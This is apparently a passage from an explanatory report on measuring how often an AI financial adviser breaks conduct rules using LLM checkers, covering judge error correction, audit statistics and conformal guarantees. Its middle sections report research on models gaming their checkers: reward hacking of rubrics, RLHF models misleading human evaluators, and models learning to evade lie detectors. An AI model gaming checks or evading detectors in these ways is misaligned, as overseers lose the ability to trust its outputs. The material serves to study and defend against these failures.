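A judge with a specificity of 0.954 should flag about 4.6% of responses even if none of them contains a cue. The rates for real participants look plausible given that specificity, but the 1.9% rate for the control dialogues, in which the model had no goal except to help, does not.

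The mismatch is probably worse than that, because a response counts as flagged if the judge detects any of the eight cues. If each check had an independent 4.6% chance of a false alarm, the judge would flag 31% of responses that contain no cue (a specificity of 0.688). That is a larger share than it flagged when the model had instructions to manipulate people.

If all the flags in the control dialogues were mistakes, as the last column assumes, the false alarm rate would be 1.9% per response, or about 0.24% per cue if the eight checks are independent. On the clear cases it was about 19 times as high. The most likely explanation is that even the clear negative examples in the validation set looked more like manipulation than an ordinary helpful answer does. The published figures may also not pool the cues in this way. But a company that used the paper's 0.954 to correct its own flag rate could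 be badly wrong, because a checker's error rates depend on the messages it is checking.

The difference between the two steering conditions is less sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, its false alarms largely cancel when one condition's rate is subtracted from the other's. Explicit steering then adds 23 or 24 percentage points at either specificity, 0.954 or 0.981.

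### Labelling the company's own messages

The company could measure the checker's errors on its own messages instead, by having people label a sample of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, putting the estimates into the Rogan-Gladen formula, and giving a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of labels. They count correct answers and not violations, but the mathematics is the same. The variance of the estimate is approximately

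$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{(1-v)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\frac{v^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of messages the checker has judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of compliant and rule-breaking messages in the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, with 200 calibration examples. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

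However, corrected intervals can be very wide. Suppose people label 1,000 of the adviser's messages, chosen at random. The term with *n* is tiny because the checker has judged a million messages, so running it on another million would hardly help. The term with *v*² is also tiny because violations are rare. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the checker's specificity, and the margin is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The company could say only that the violation rate is probably between 0 and 2%.

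*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the checker's flag rate on all the messages and subtracts the checker's average overcount in the labelled sample. If people find 10 violations in 2,000 random messages and the checker flags 109 of the same messages, the checker overcounts by 99 in 2,000, or 4.95%. Subtracting that from the flag rate on all the messages, 5.445%, gives an estimated violation rate of about 0.5%.

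Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches. They prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. A tuned version called PPI++ does better still. It starts from the violation rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it a little if the checker flagged an unusually large or small share of that sample:

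$$\hat v = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flag rate overall} - \text{flag rate in sample})$$

The weight λ depends on how informative the checker is. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no other standard estimator improves on PPI++ with the best λ.

For the adviser's messages, the best λ is only about 0.09, so PPI++ almost ignores the checker. Chen and colleagues' variance formulas also show how many random messages people would have to label to estimate the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence:

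| Method | Messages that people must label |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | About 307,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | About 228,000 |
| People's labels alone | About 19,000 |
| PPI++ | About 17,700 |

The company would do better to ignore its checker than to use either of the first two methods, because both give full weight to the checker's verdicts and false alarms outnumber violations by about ten to one. PPI++ reduces the labelling needed by only about 8%.

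Lee and colleagues also compare their method with human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed 99.5% to improve on human labels when the violation rate is 0.5%, so the judge must make mistakes less often than the writer breaks the rule. They also tried seven recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps depends a lot on the task.

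Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose, for example, that a system answers yes-or-no questions and gets 1% of them wrong, and that the judge also gets 1% wrong, but on different questions. The judge will disagree with the system on 2% of the questions, and the system will be wrong in only half of those cases. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, somebody still has to find out which half. The problem is worse for the fund adviser's checker, which is wrong about 5% of messages, while the writer breaks the rule in only 0.5%. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

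As AI systems get better at obeying the rule, their checkers must be more accurate to save more than half of the human labelling. This makes it harder for checkers to replace human auditors.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid even if violations are more common in the calibration set than in ordinary use, as long as the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Companies often build such calibration sets because a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about five violations. If half of the calibration messages broke the rule, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would still average the true 0.5%, but prediction-powered inference would give about 5.9%. The checker's misses slightly outnumber its false alarms in such a set, so prediction-powered inference would raise the flag rate when it should lower it a great deal.

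### When the writer changes

A company can reuse a Rogan-Gladen calibration set for a new version of its adviser only if the checker has the same error rates on both versions. Reusing the set saves a lot of labelling.

Suppose the new adviser breaks the rule exactly as often as the old one but writes a little more dramatically, which lowers the checker's specificity from 0.95 to 0.945. The flag rate rises to 5.9%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated violation rate of 1.06%, more than double the true rate. If the new style instead raises the specificity to 0.955, the estimate falls slightly below zero. The company could then claim to have eliminated violations even though only the adviser's tone had changed.

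*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Fiedler had another model, Mistral Large, judge the answers, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction using the same judge error rates for both models. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind, so someone who saw only this result would have been very confident that the worse model was better.

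The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality by *J*, the sum of its sensitivity and specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *J* was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by *J*, so a *J* close to zero greatly magnifies any error in the numerator.

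Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, though its interval still excluded the true difference.

Fiedler sensibly recommends checking whether *J* differs between the models before sharing calibration data, but a shared correction can mislead even when the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the data were consistent with no difference in *J*, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with another, and both intervals excluded zero. A high *J* doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either. The fund adviser's checker has a *J* of 0.89, far higher than any judge's in Fiedler's study, but violations are so rare that a small change in specificity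 doubles the estimated violation rate.

The checker's error rates can also change even if the writer stays the same. Suppose its specificity is 0.99 on routine messages but only 0.75 on messages about losses, which often sound frightening for good reason. If one compliant message in six is about losses, the overall specificity is 0.95. After a fall in the stock market, that share might rise to one in four, which would lower the overall specificity to 0.93. A company that still uses 0.95 will then estimate that 2.7% of its messages break the rule, although the true rate is still 0.5%.

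*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can use separate error rates for different kinds of output. That would solve the problem after the market fell, provided someone had already made messages about losses a separate category and labelled enough of them.

Fiedler also gives a checklist for reporting results from a judge. A report should state whether its figures are raw or corrected, where the calibration data came from and what the confidence interval covers. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval. If these look bad, the company should make a weaker claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

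### Combining checkers

A company that promises to obey the truth, bias and argument rules needs a checker for each, and a message has to pass all three. If each checker has a specificity of 0.95 and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of compliant messages, roughly 140,000 a day in the example.

Whether the checkers' errors are independent makes little difference to this total. It would be 5% if all three checkers made their mistakes on the same messages and 15% if no two did. The number of rules matters much more. With 20 rules and independent errors, the checkers would wrongly flag 64% of compliant messages for breaking at least one rule. The documents that companies publish about their models' behaviour can easily contain more than 20 testable statements.

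Using several checkers for the *same* rule can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company has three checkers apply the bias rule and flags a message only if at least two of them find a violation. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 49,750 a day to about 7,200, and the number of violations caught rises from 4,700 to about 4,950. About 41% of flagged messages would be real violations.

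But language models may well make the same mistakes as each other. If all three checkers wrongly flag the same 2% of compliant messages, perhaps because these contain accurate but alarming warnings, the majority vote raises about 22,600 false alarms, even though each checker still has a specificity of 0.95.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how alike different models are. It compares reviews of 82 scientific papers by people and by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Criticisms by two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The paper concludes that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives.

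Kim and colleagues measured shared criticisms, many of them correct, so their results don't show how often the models share errors. Still, the three models tend to notice the same things even though they come from different companies, so an auditor shouldn't assume that their mistakes are independent. The auditor can test this by giving all the checkers the same labelled messages and counting how often they get the same message wrong.

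### Audits that find nothing

Suppose an independent auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen messages and finds no violations, which is the result a company would most like to report. If the true violation rate is *v*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *v*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *v* is about 0.1%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages.

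If a system sends a million messages a day, a violation rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 violations a day. To show that fewer than one message in a million breaks the rule, an auditor would have to read about 3 million messages and find no violations.

The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The checker alone would flag about 150 of the 3,000 messages even if they all complied. If an audit that relies on the checker reports no violations, somebody must have reviewed those flags and dismissed them all, and readers should ask who did this and by what standard.

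Small audits are easy to pass. At the example's true violation rate of 0.5%, an auditor who reads 300 messages has a 22% chance of finding no violations. If the company commissions ten such audits, there is a 92% chance that at least one finds none. The company could publish only that one, so an outsider needs to know how many audits there were.

The company can learn more from the same amount of reading if it uses the checker to choose which messages people label. The figures above for human labelling assumed a random sample of the whole day's output. If people instead labelled 2,000 random flagged messages and 3,000 random passed ones, the flagged sample would contain about 170 violations. That implies 4,700 violations among all the day's flagged messages, give or take about 670. If the passed sample contains none, at most about 940 violations got through, with 95% confidence. Together,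 these results put the violation rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.63%. This method takes 5,000 labels, while a random sample of all messages would need about 19,000 for similar precision. It also doesn't depend on error rates from any earlier test.

The company's estimate of missed violations depends on how accurately people label the sample of passed messages. If they wrongly call 1% of compliant messages violations, they will report about 30 violations in a sample that really contains about one. The company would then estimate that its checker misses around 10,000 violations a day, when the true number is 300. For the borderline cues on which professors and laypeople hardly agreed, it may be impossible to say which of those 30 labels are mistakes.

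## Do the error rates hold when the writer is optimised against the checker?

An auditor measures a checker's sensitivity and specificity on ordinary messages. If the company then selects or trains for messages that both persuade savers and pass the checker, the messages savers receive will contain a larger share of the checker's mistakes than ordinary messages do.

### The best of 100 drafts

Suppose the fund adviser writes many drafts of each message, and one draft in ten breaks the bias rule. The checker misses 6% of these violations and wrongly rejects 5% of compliant drafts. Out of 10,000 drafts, it passes 60 violations and 8,550 compliant drafts. If the adviser sent the first draft that passed, about 0.7% of its messages would therefore break the rule.

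But the company earns money when people switch funds, so it collects 100 passing drafts and sends the one that another model predicts will be most persuasive. If violations are always more persuasive than compliant drafts, the company will send a violation whenever the 100 drafts include at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%, even though nobody has changed the checker. With 10 drafts it would be about 7%, and with 1,000 a violation would be almost certain.

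Running the checker on the sent messages wouldn't reveal this, because the checker has already passed them all. Its flag rate would be zero, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would give an impossible violation rate of −5.6%.

The assumption that violations always persuade better is extreme. A milder one is that persuasiveness follows a bell curve for both violations and compliant drafts, with the same spread but a higher average for violations.

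| Persuasiveness of violations | Chance that the sent message breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Same as compliant drafts | 0.7% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | About 5.5% |
| Two standard deviations higher on average | About 20% |
| Always higher | About 50% |

It isn't clear which row is realistic. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, fabricated information didn't make a model more persuasive, but the most persuasive settings also produced many more inaccurate claims. Choosing the most persuasive draft could therefore favour false claims even if they only correlate with persuasiveness and don't add to it.

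The calculation also treats the drafts as independent. Drafts for the same saver will resemble each other, and if the checker tends to miss either all the violations in a batch or none of them, fewer messages will be affected than calculated.

### Training against a learned judge

Training can have the same effect as picking drafts, and researchers have studied it for longer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the writer to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

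Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a writer against a small reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

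$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised writer has moved from the original. The constant α captures the early gains and β the later damage, so the score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, held up better.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why a reward model's score diverges from true quality. The first is that part of a high score is luck. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. Quality would still rise with the score, so luck doesn't explain why it falls. They attribute the fall to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring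 longer answers higher long after the extra length has stopped improving them.

Their gold standard was a model, so the experiment couldn't show whether optimised answers also fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall error rate in that version reached 58.5%, worse than random guessing between the two options.

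Those models are long out of date, but the result is awkward for an auditor who wants people to supply the ground truth, because optimising a model against an imitation of human judgement can make the human judgements less accurate too. However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had limited time, and people with more time might have done better.

Recent studies replace the reward model with a language-model judge, which often applies a rubric (a list of written criteria, much like an output-level rule). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On ordinary answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed with the panel on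 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the writer had newly gained credit and measured how often the whole panel rejected that credit. With the weak judge, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. A better checker therefore helps a good deal, though they ran each configuration only once.

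Even accurate checking didn't stop the writer from exploiting gaps in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 86% of medical prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78%. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points but was wordier and less accurate. Similarly, an adviser trained against a list of eight manipulative cues could learn to use one that isn't on the list.

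High agreement on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to what happens in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a gold judge. One that scored answers directly, using rubrics, reached an alpha of 0.90, and another that reasoned before scoring reached 0.89. Both figures are far better than the agreement researchers have reported for judges of manipulation. Yet writers trained against the direct judge ended with poor gold scores, while writers trained against the reasoning judge ended with high ones. But wording can sway learned judges, and on inspection at least one of the high-scoring writers had learned to mislead both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which judges a separate benchmark.

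Cundy and Gleave (2025) show in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* why average error rates can mislead. Their detector reads a model's internal activations, not its text, but the model has the same incentive to evade it. When labelling the training data, they gave an undetected lie 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If a detector with 70% sensitivity caught lies at random, a lie would earn −0.1 points on average (0.3 × 2 − 0.7), far less than a true answer, so models should learn to be honest. But when sensitivity was below roughly 70–75%, models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time, because they had learned which lies the detector missed. Above 90% sensitivity, they mostly stayed honest.

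### Drift

A checker's error rates can also change when nobody is optimising against it, as in the examples of the more dramatic new adviser and the fall in the stock market. New kinds of customer can have the same effect. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier work in which lie detectors coped moderately well with such shifts, but they trained and tested their own detector on the same kind of data, and they say that more research is needed before anyone relies on detectors to cope with them.

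Drift changes the messages without selecting for the checker's mistakes. Suppose new customers ask about pensions, which the checker handles less well, and its sensitivity falls from 0.94 to 0.84. Among the earlier example's million messages a day, missed violations would rise from 300 to 800. That is a serious decline, but missed violations would still make up less than 0.1% of delivered messages. The company can measure the new error rates on a fresh random sample labelled by humans and use them until the next change. If the company instead trains the adviser against the updated checker, the next round of training rewards whatever the checker still misses. Many statistical guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that new messages resemble the calibration set, and either kind of change can break that assumption.

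A company can optimise against its checker without meaning to. For example, it might try ten versions of the adviser, drop those with a high flag rate and keep the one that sells best. This selects among versions in the same way that the 100-draft example selects among drafts. Models can also learn to manipulate without anyone asking them to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user approval, and the models developed manipulative strategies that standard evaluations may not detect.

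### Keeping the checker out of training

If the writer is never trained on the checker's verdicts, it can't learn directly from them what the checker misses. This precaution would not have changed the 100-draft example, which involved no training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested selection alone. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. For a single program, its approval rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate of 27%. For the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap was 59 points, and the true success rate was 29%.

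Choosing prompts can do similar damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats training, selection and prompts as ways the same failure can arise. It cites Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which found a pass rate of 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases when the judge was exploited, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline.

To get the full benefit, the company would have to keep the checker's verdicts away from whoever chooses the drafts, prompts and versions. If it also uses the checker to block messages, it can't do this completely, but it can send the first draft that passes, which keeps violations at 0.7% in the example.

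### Holding back a second checker

The company could keep a second checker that isn't used in training or selection and run it on the sent messages. If the second checker had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, it would flag about 50% of messages in the 100-draft example (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.05), which the company would easily notice.

Zhou's results suggest that we can't expect different judges to make independent errors. He trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school maths problems. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of the answers were correct. Judges not used in the training were fooled as well. Before the training, a Llama judge accepted 75% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted 65% and 57%, so it could hardly tell them apart. Training against three judges from different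 companies, all of which had to approve, made the problem worse. A larger judge outside the group had accepted 56% of wrong answers, and after this training it accepted 85%.

This is a preprint by a single author, and he kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning. When the model could reason and was mostly right, the gap was much smaller. With a different model, only three of five training runs went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel also exposed the weak judge's mistakes. So if a second checker starts flagging outputs, that is good evidence of a problem, but if it flags nothing, it may be missing the same errors as the first.

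Zhou made a judge much harder to fool by having it write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when he only told it to recompute the answer. A truth checker could do something similar by looking up the index fund's return before reading the adviser's figure. A bias checker probably could not, because there is no single correct message to write down in advance.

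A second checker also loses its independence with use. If the company revises the adviser whenever the second checker flags a problem, and keeps the version flagged least, the company also selects for violations that the second checker misses.

### Retraining on discovered errors

The company can have people label some of the messages that passed, then retrain the checker on the violations they find. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if a developer divides the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises by

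$$\beta d \log k$$

where β is now the corresponding constant for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. Retraining does nothing about the part of a high score that is luck. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their other results and didn't test it, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing.

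Finding the errors gets harder as well. When half of the sent messages break the rule, the company will find about ten violations by labelling 20 messages. After a few successful rounds, it might need to label thousands to find as many, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that people could miss some of the violations.

Another option is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al., 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the writer can't settle on exploiting a fixed list. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any criteria missing from the full rubric.

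### Limiting optimisation

The remaining defence is to optimise less. In the 100-draft example, choosing from 10 drafts instead of 100 cuts violations from 50% to 7%.

Developers often penalise the writer during training for moving too far from the original model, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent the eventual collapse in gold scores. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, however, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero even when the detector's sensitivity was only about 70%. They also found that models trained on a fixed set of answers, rather than on their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities. That is much lower than 85%, but would still be far too high a violation rate for a financial adviser.

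The checker's own scores don't show when to stop training early. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, those scores were still at or near their highest at the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. The researchers propose a signal that needs no outside judge, based on how much the writer's answers still depend on seeing the rubric. It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score in every run.

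Stopping early also leaves the adviser somewhat less persuasive, and a company that earns money from each switch has a reason to continue. An outsider who sees only the sent messages can't tell whether the adviser wrote one draft of each or a hundred, so the auditor has to ask how many drafts, prompts and versions the company tried and how it chose among them.

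## What can be guaranteed about a learned checker, by statistics or by proof?

A measured error rate describes how a checker did on past messages. Statisticians can also set the checker's threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of future violations, if certain assumptions hold. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program never does a forbidden thing, whatever input it receives. Either guarantee would strengthen a company's claim of compliance, but both depend on a correct definition of a violation.

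### Setting a threshold with 199 violations

Most learned checkers give each message a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for choosing this threshold. Suppose the fund adviser's company has 199 messages that people have confirmed as violations of the bias rule. The company runs the checker on them, sorts the scores, and from then on flags every message that scores at or above the tenth-lowest score.

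If a new violation comes from the same source as the other 199 and nothing distinguishes it from them, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The checker misses it only if its score is in the bottom ten places, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only lower that chance.

This argument assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the 200 violations were equally likely to arrive in any order. It holds regardless of how the checker works or how good it is. But the guarantee is narrower than it sounds.

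A guarantee that a checker misses only 5% of violations doesn't limit false alarms. A checker that gave every message a random score would also meet this guarantee, because it would flag about 95% of all messages. A company that advertises the guarantee should therefore also publish how many compliant messages the checker blocks.

The 199 violations also have to come from a random sample of the adviser's messages. If 0.5% of the messages break the rule, people would have to read about 40,000 to find that many. Confirming 199 violations among messages the checker has already flagged would take much less reading, but that set would leave out every violation the checker misses. If the checker missed 6% of violations at its old threshold, the new threshold would miss those and 5% of the rest, or 10.7% in total.

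The 5% is also an average over all violations. Suppose 90% of violations use peer pressure and the checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% appeal to fear and the checker misses 41% of those. The average is exactly 5%, but the checker gives much less protection to a saver who receives the frightening messages.

Finally, the 5% miss rate is an average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With 199 violations in each set, about one set in twenty gives a threshold that misses nearly 8% of violations or more. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 5%, the company would need to set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest, which would cause more false alarms.

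Choosing the most persuasive of 100 drafts breaks exchangeability, because violations in the chosen drafts are no longer like those in the calibration set.

### Deleting claims until the rest are true

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the same reasoning to the truth rule. Its system splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes the claims below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer. To set the threshold, people first label the claims in a set of example answers as true or false. For each answer, the system finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. It then chooses a threshold high enough for, say, 90% of the answers, with a small correction for the size of the set. After this filtering, a new answer from the same source has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

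With *n* calibration answers and a permitted error rate of α, they prove that

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit shows that the method deletes no more than its scores require, but how much that is depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. In tests with GPT-4, raising the share of fully correct biographies from about 25% to about 80% meant removing around half the claims. The biography of a Romanian activist was left with only his dates, nationality and occupation. On real search-engine questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

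Mohri and Hashimoto say their guarantee holds for any definition of support, whether the judge is an expert, a crd-worker or an automated fact-checker. This makes the method flexible, but it also lets a company get a valid guarantee from a bad judge. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels. They also counted subjective claims as acceptable, so "you should switch this week" could stay in the adviser's message without affecting the guarantee.

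Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee, which holds on average, did not hold equally for everyone. The chance that a filtered biography met the target varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page, which they used as a stand-in for how much a model had learned about that person. An exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions, unless the filter deletes so much that the answer is useless. But a company can get a separate guarantee for each of several groups named in advance, such as messages about losses and messages about pensions. Cherian and colleagues' method did this for different levels of popularity by keeping fewer claims about obscure people.

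To give a 90% chance that an answer to a medical question had no unsupported claims, the filter had to remove most of the claims. It kept an average of 24% using a standard score and 39% using a score trained for the purpose. It removed almost all of one answer about the shingles vaccine. As an alternative, the researchers kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers and gave each answer a calibrated probability of having no unsupported claims, which was 63% for the vaccine answer. On biographies, they allowed up to three false claims per answer because the scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims.

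GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims in the medical experiment by comparing each one with a reference answer, which was sometimes machine-written. The guarantee is therefore about which claims GPT-3.5-Turbo would have accepted, just as human labels would make it about which claims those humans would accept.

Cherian and colleagues extend the method beyond truth, for example to toxic content, provided that deleting a claim never makes an answer worse. The bias rule can fail this condition. If the adviser writes, "If you wait, you could lose your savings, but this has never happened to a fund like yours," deleting the second half turns a fair warning into an appeal to fear.

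### When the new messages are different

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this kind of filter on models that could draw on reference documents. They object to the usual measure of success because it counts an empty answer as factually correct, so a company could reach any target by sending nothing. When they also counted how many answers still contained a claim, the filters looked much less useful at high levels of factuality.

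They then deliberately broke exchangeability. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from smaller models, factuality could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Factuality also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Putting the same proportion of false claims into the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. The company would also have to know that proportion in advance, and when the researchers underestimated it, factuality stayed far below the target.

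A larger scoring model didn't reliably help. In one family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the general language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. The main expense is therefore labeling, because people have to label a new calibration set whenever the messages change.

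Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out a minimum cost that applies even to a perfect checker. Let *μ* be the share of all outputs that are wrong, α the share that the company will tolerate among those it sends, and *p* the share that it sends. At most α*p* of all outputs can be both wrong and sent. The withheld outputs can't account for more errors than there are withheld outputs, so

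$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

When the adviser sent the most persuasive of 100 drafts, up to half of its messages broke the rule. If half did, the company would have to withhold at least 49.5% of all messages, even with a perfect checker, so that only 1% of those still sent broke the rule. A real checker can't rank messages perfectly, so the company would have to withhold more.

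Kotte tested six open-weight models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. On one set of questions the models were wrong about 80% of the time, so a 10% error target would mean withholding at least 78% of the answers. When he set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another whose base error rate was above the target, the error rate of the released outputs was also above the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusted the threshold after each result failed just as often, at all seven speeds of adjustment he tried. A monitor that was told whether each output was correct rightly declined to certify any of the 16, but a company rarely has that information for every message it sends, let alone for those it withholds.

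Kotte is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but the minimum follows from three lines of algebra that readers can check. The minimum also gives a company a cheap first test. If people label a random sample and find far more violations than the target allows, the company should improve the writer before paying to certify the checker.

### Proofs about neural networks

A statistical guarantee always leaves some chance that the checker will miss a violation. A proof can cover every possible input, but it needs a formal statement of the rule, and nobody has one for "exploits a psychological weakness".

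Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to write such rules down. Their example is a self-driving car that must slow down whenever a stop sign appears. It is hopeless to define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so they train a second network *g* to recognise one and use it inside the formal rule. With *f* as the network that drives the car, the rule becomes:

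$$\text{if } g(x)=\text{yes, then } f(x)=\text{decelerate, for every image } x$$

They call *g* a *specification network*. For a fund adviser, *f* would generate the text and *g* would check it. The company would try to prove that *g(f(x))* is "no violation" for every prompt *x*.

To prove a rule like this, the program turns both networks into equations, one for each artificial neuron, and uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies all the equations and breaks the rule. Any such input is a counterexample that developers can study. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds for all inputs.

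Such a proof about the adviser would not cover violations that *g* fails to recognise. If *g* misses 6% of violations, the writer could produce any of those in answer to any prompt without contradicting the proof. A less sensitive *g* makes the theorem easier to prove, and a *g* that never flags anything makes it trivial. If developers retrain the writer until the proof succeeds, they favour writers whose violations *g* misses.

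Xie and colleagues recognise that their whole approach depends on an adequate *g*. They advise training it on different data from *f*, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference versions. An official *g* would stop each company from choosing a lenient one, but the regulator would still have to decide whose labels to train it on.

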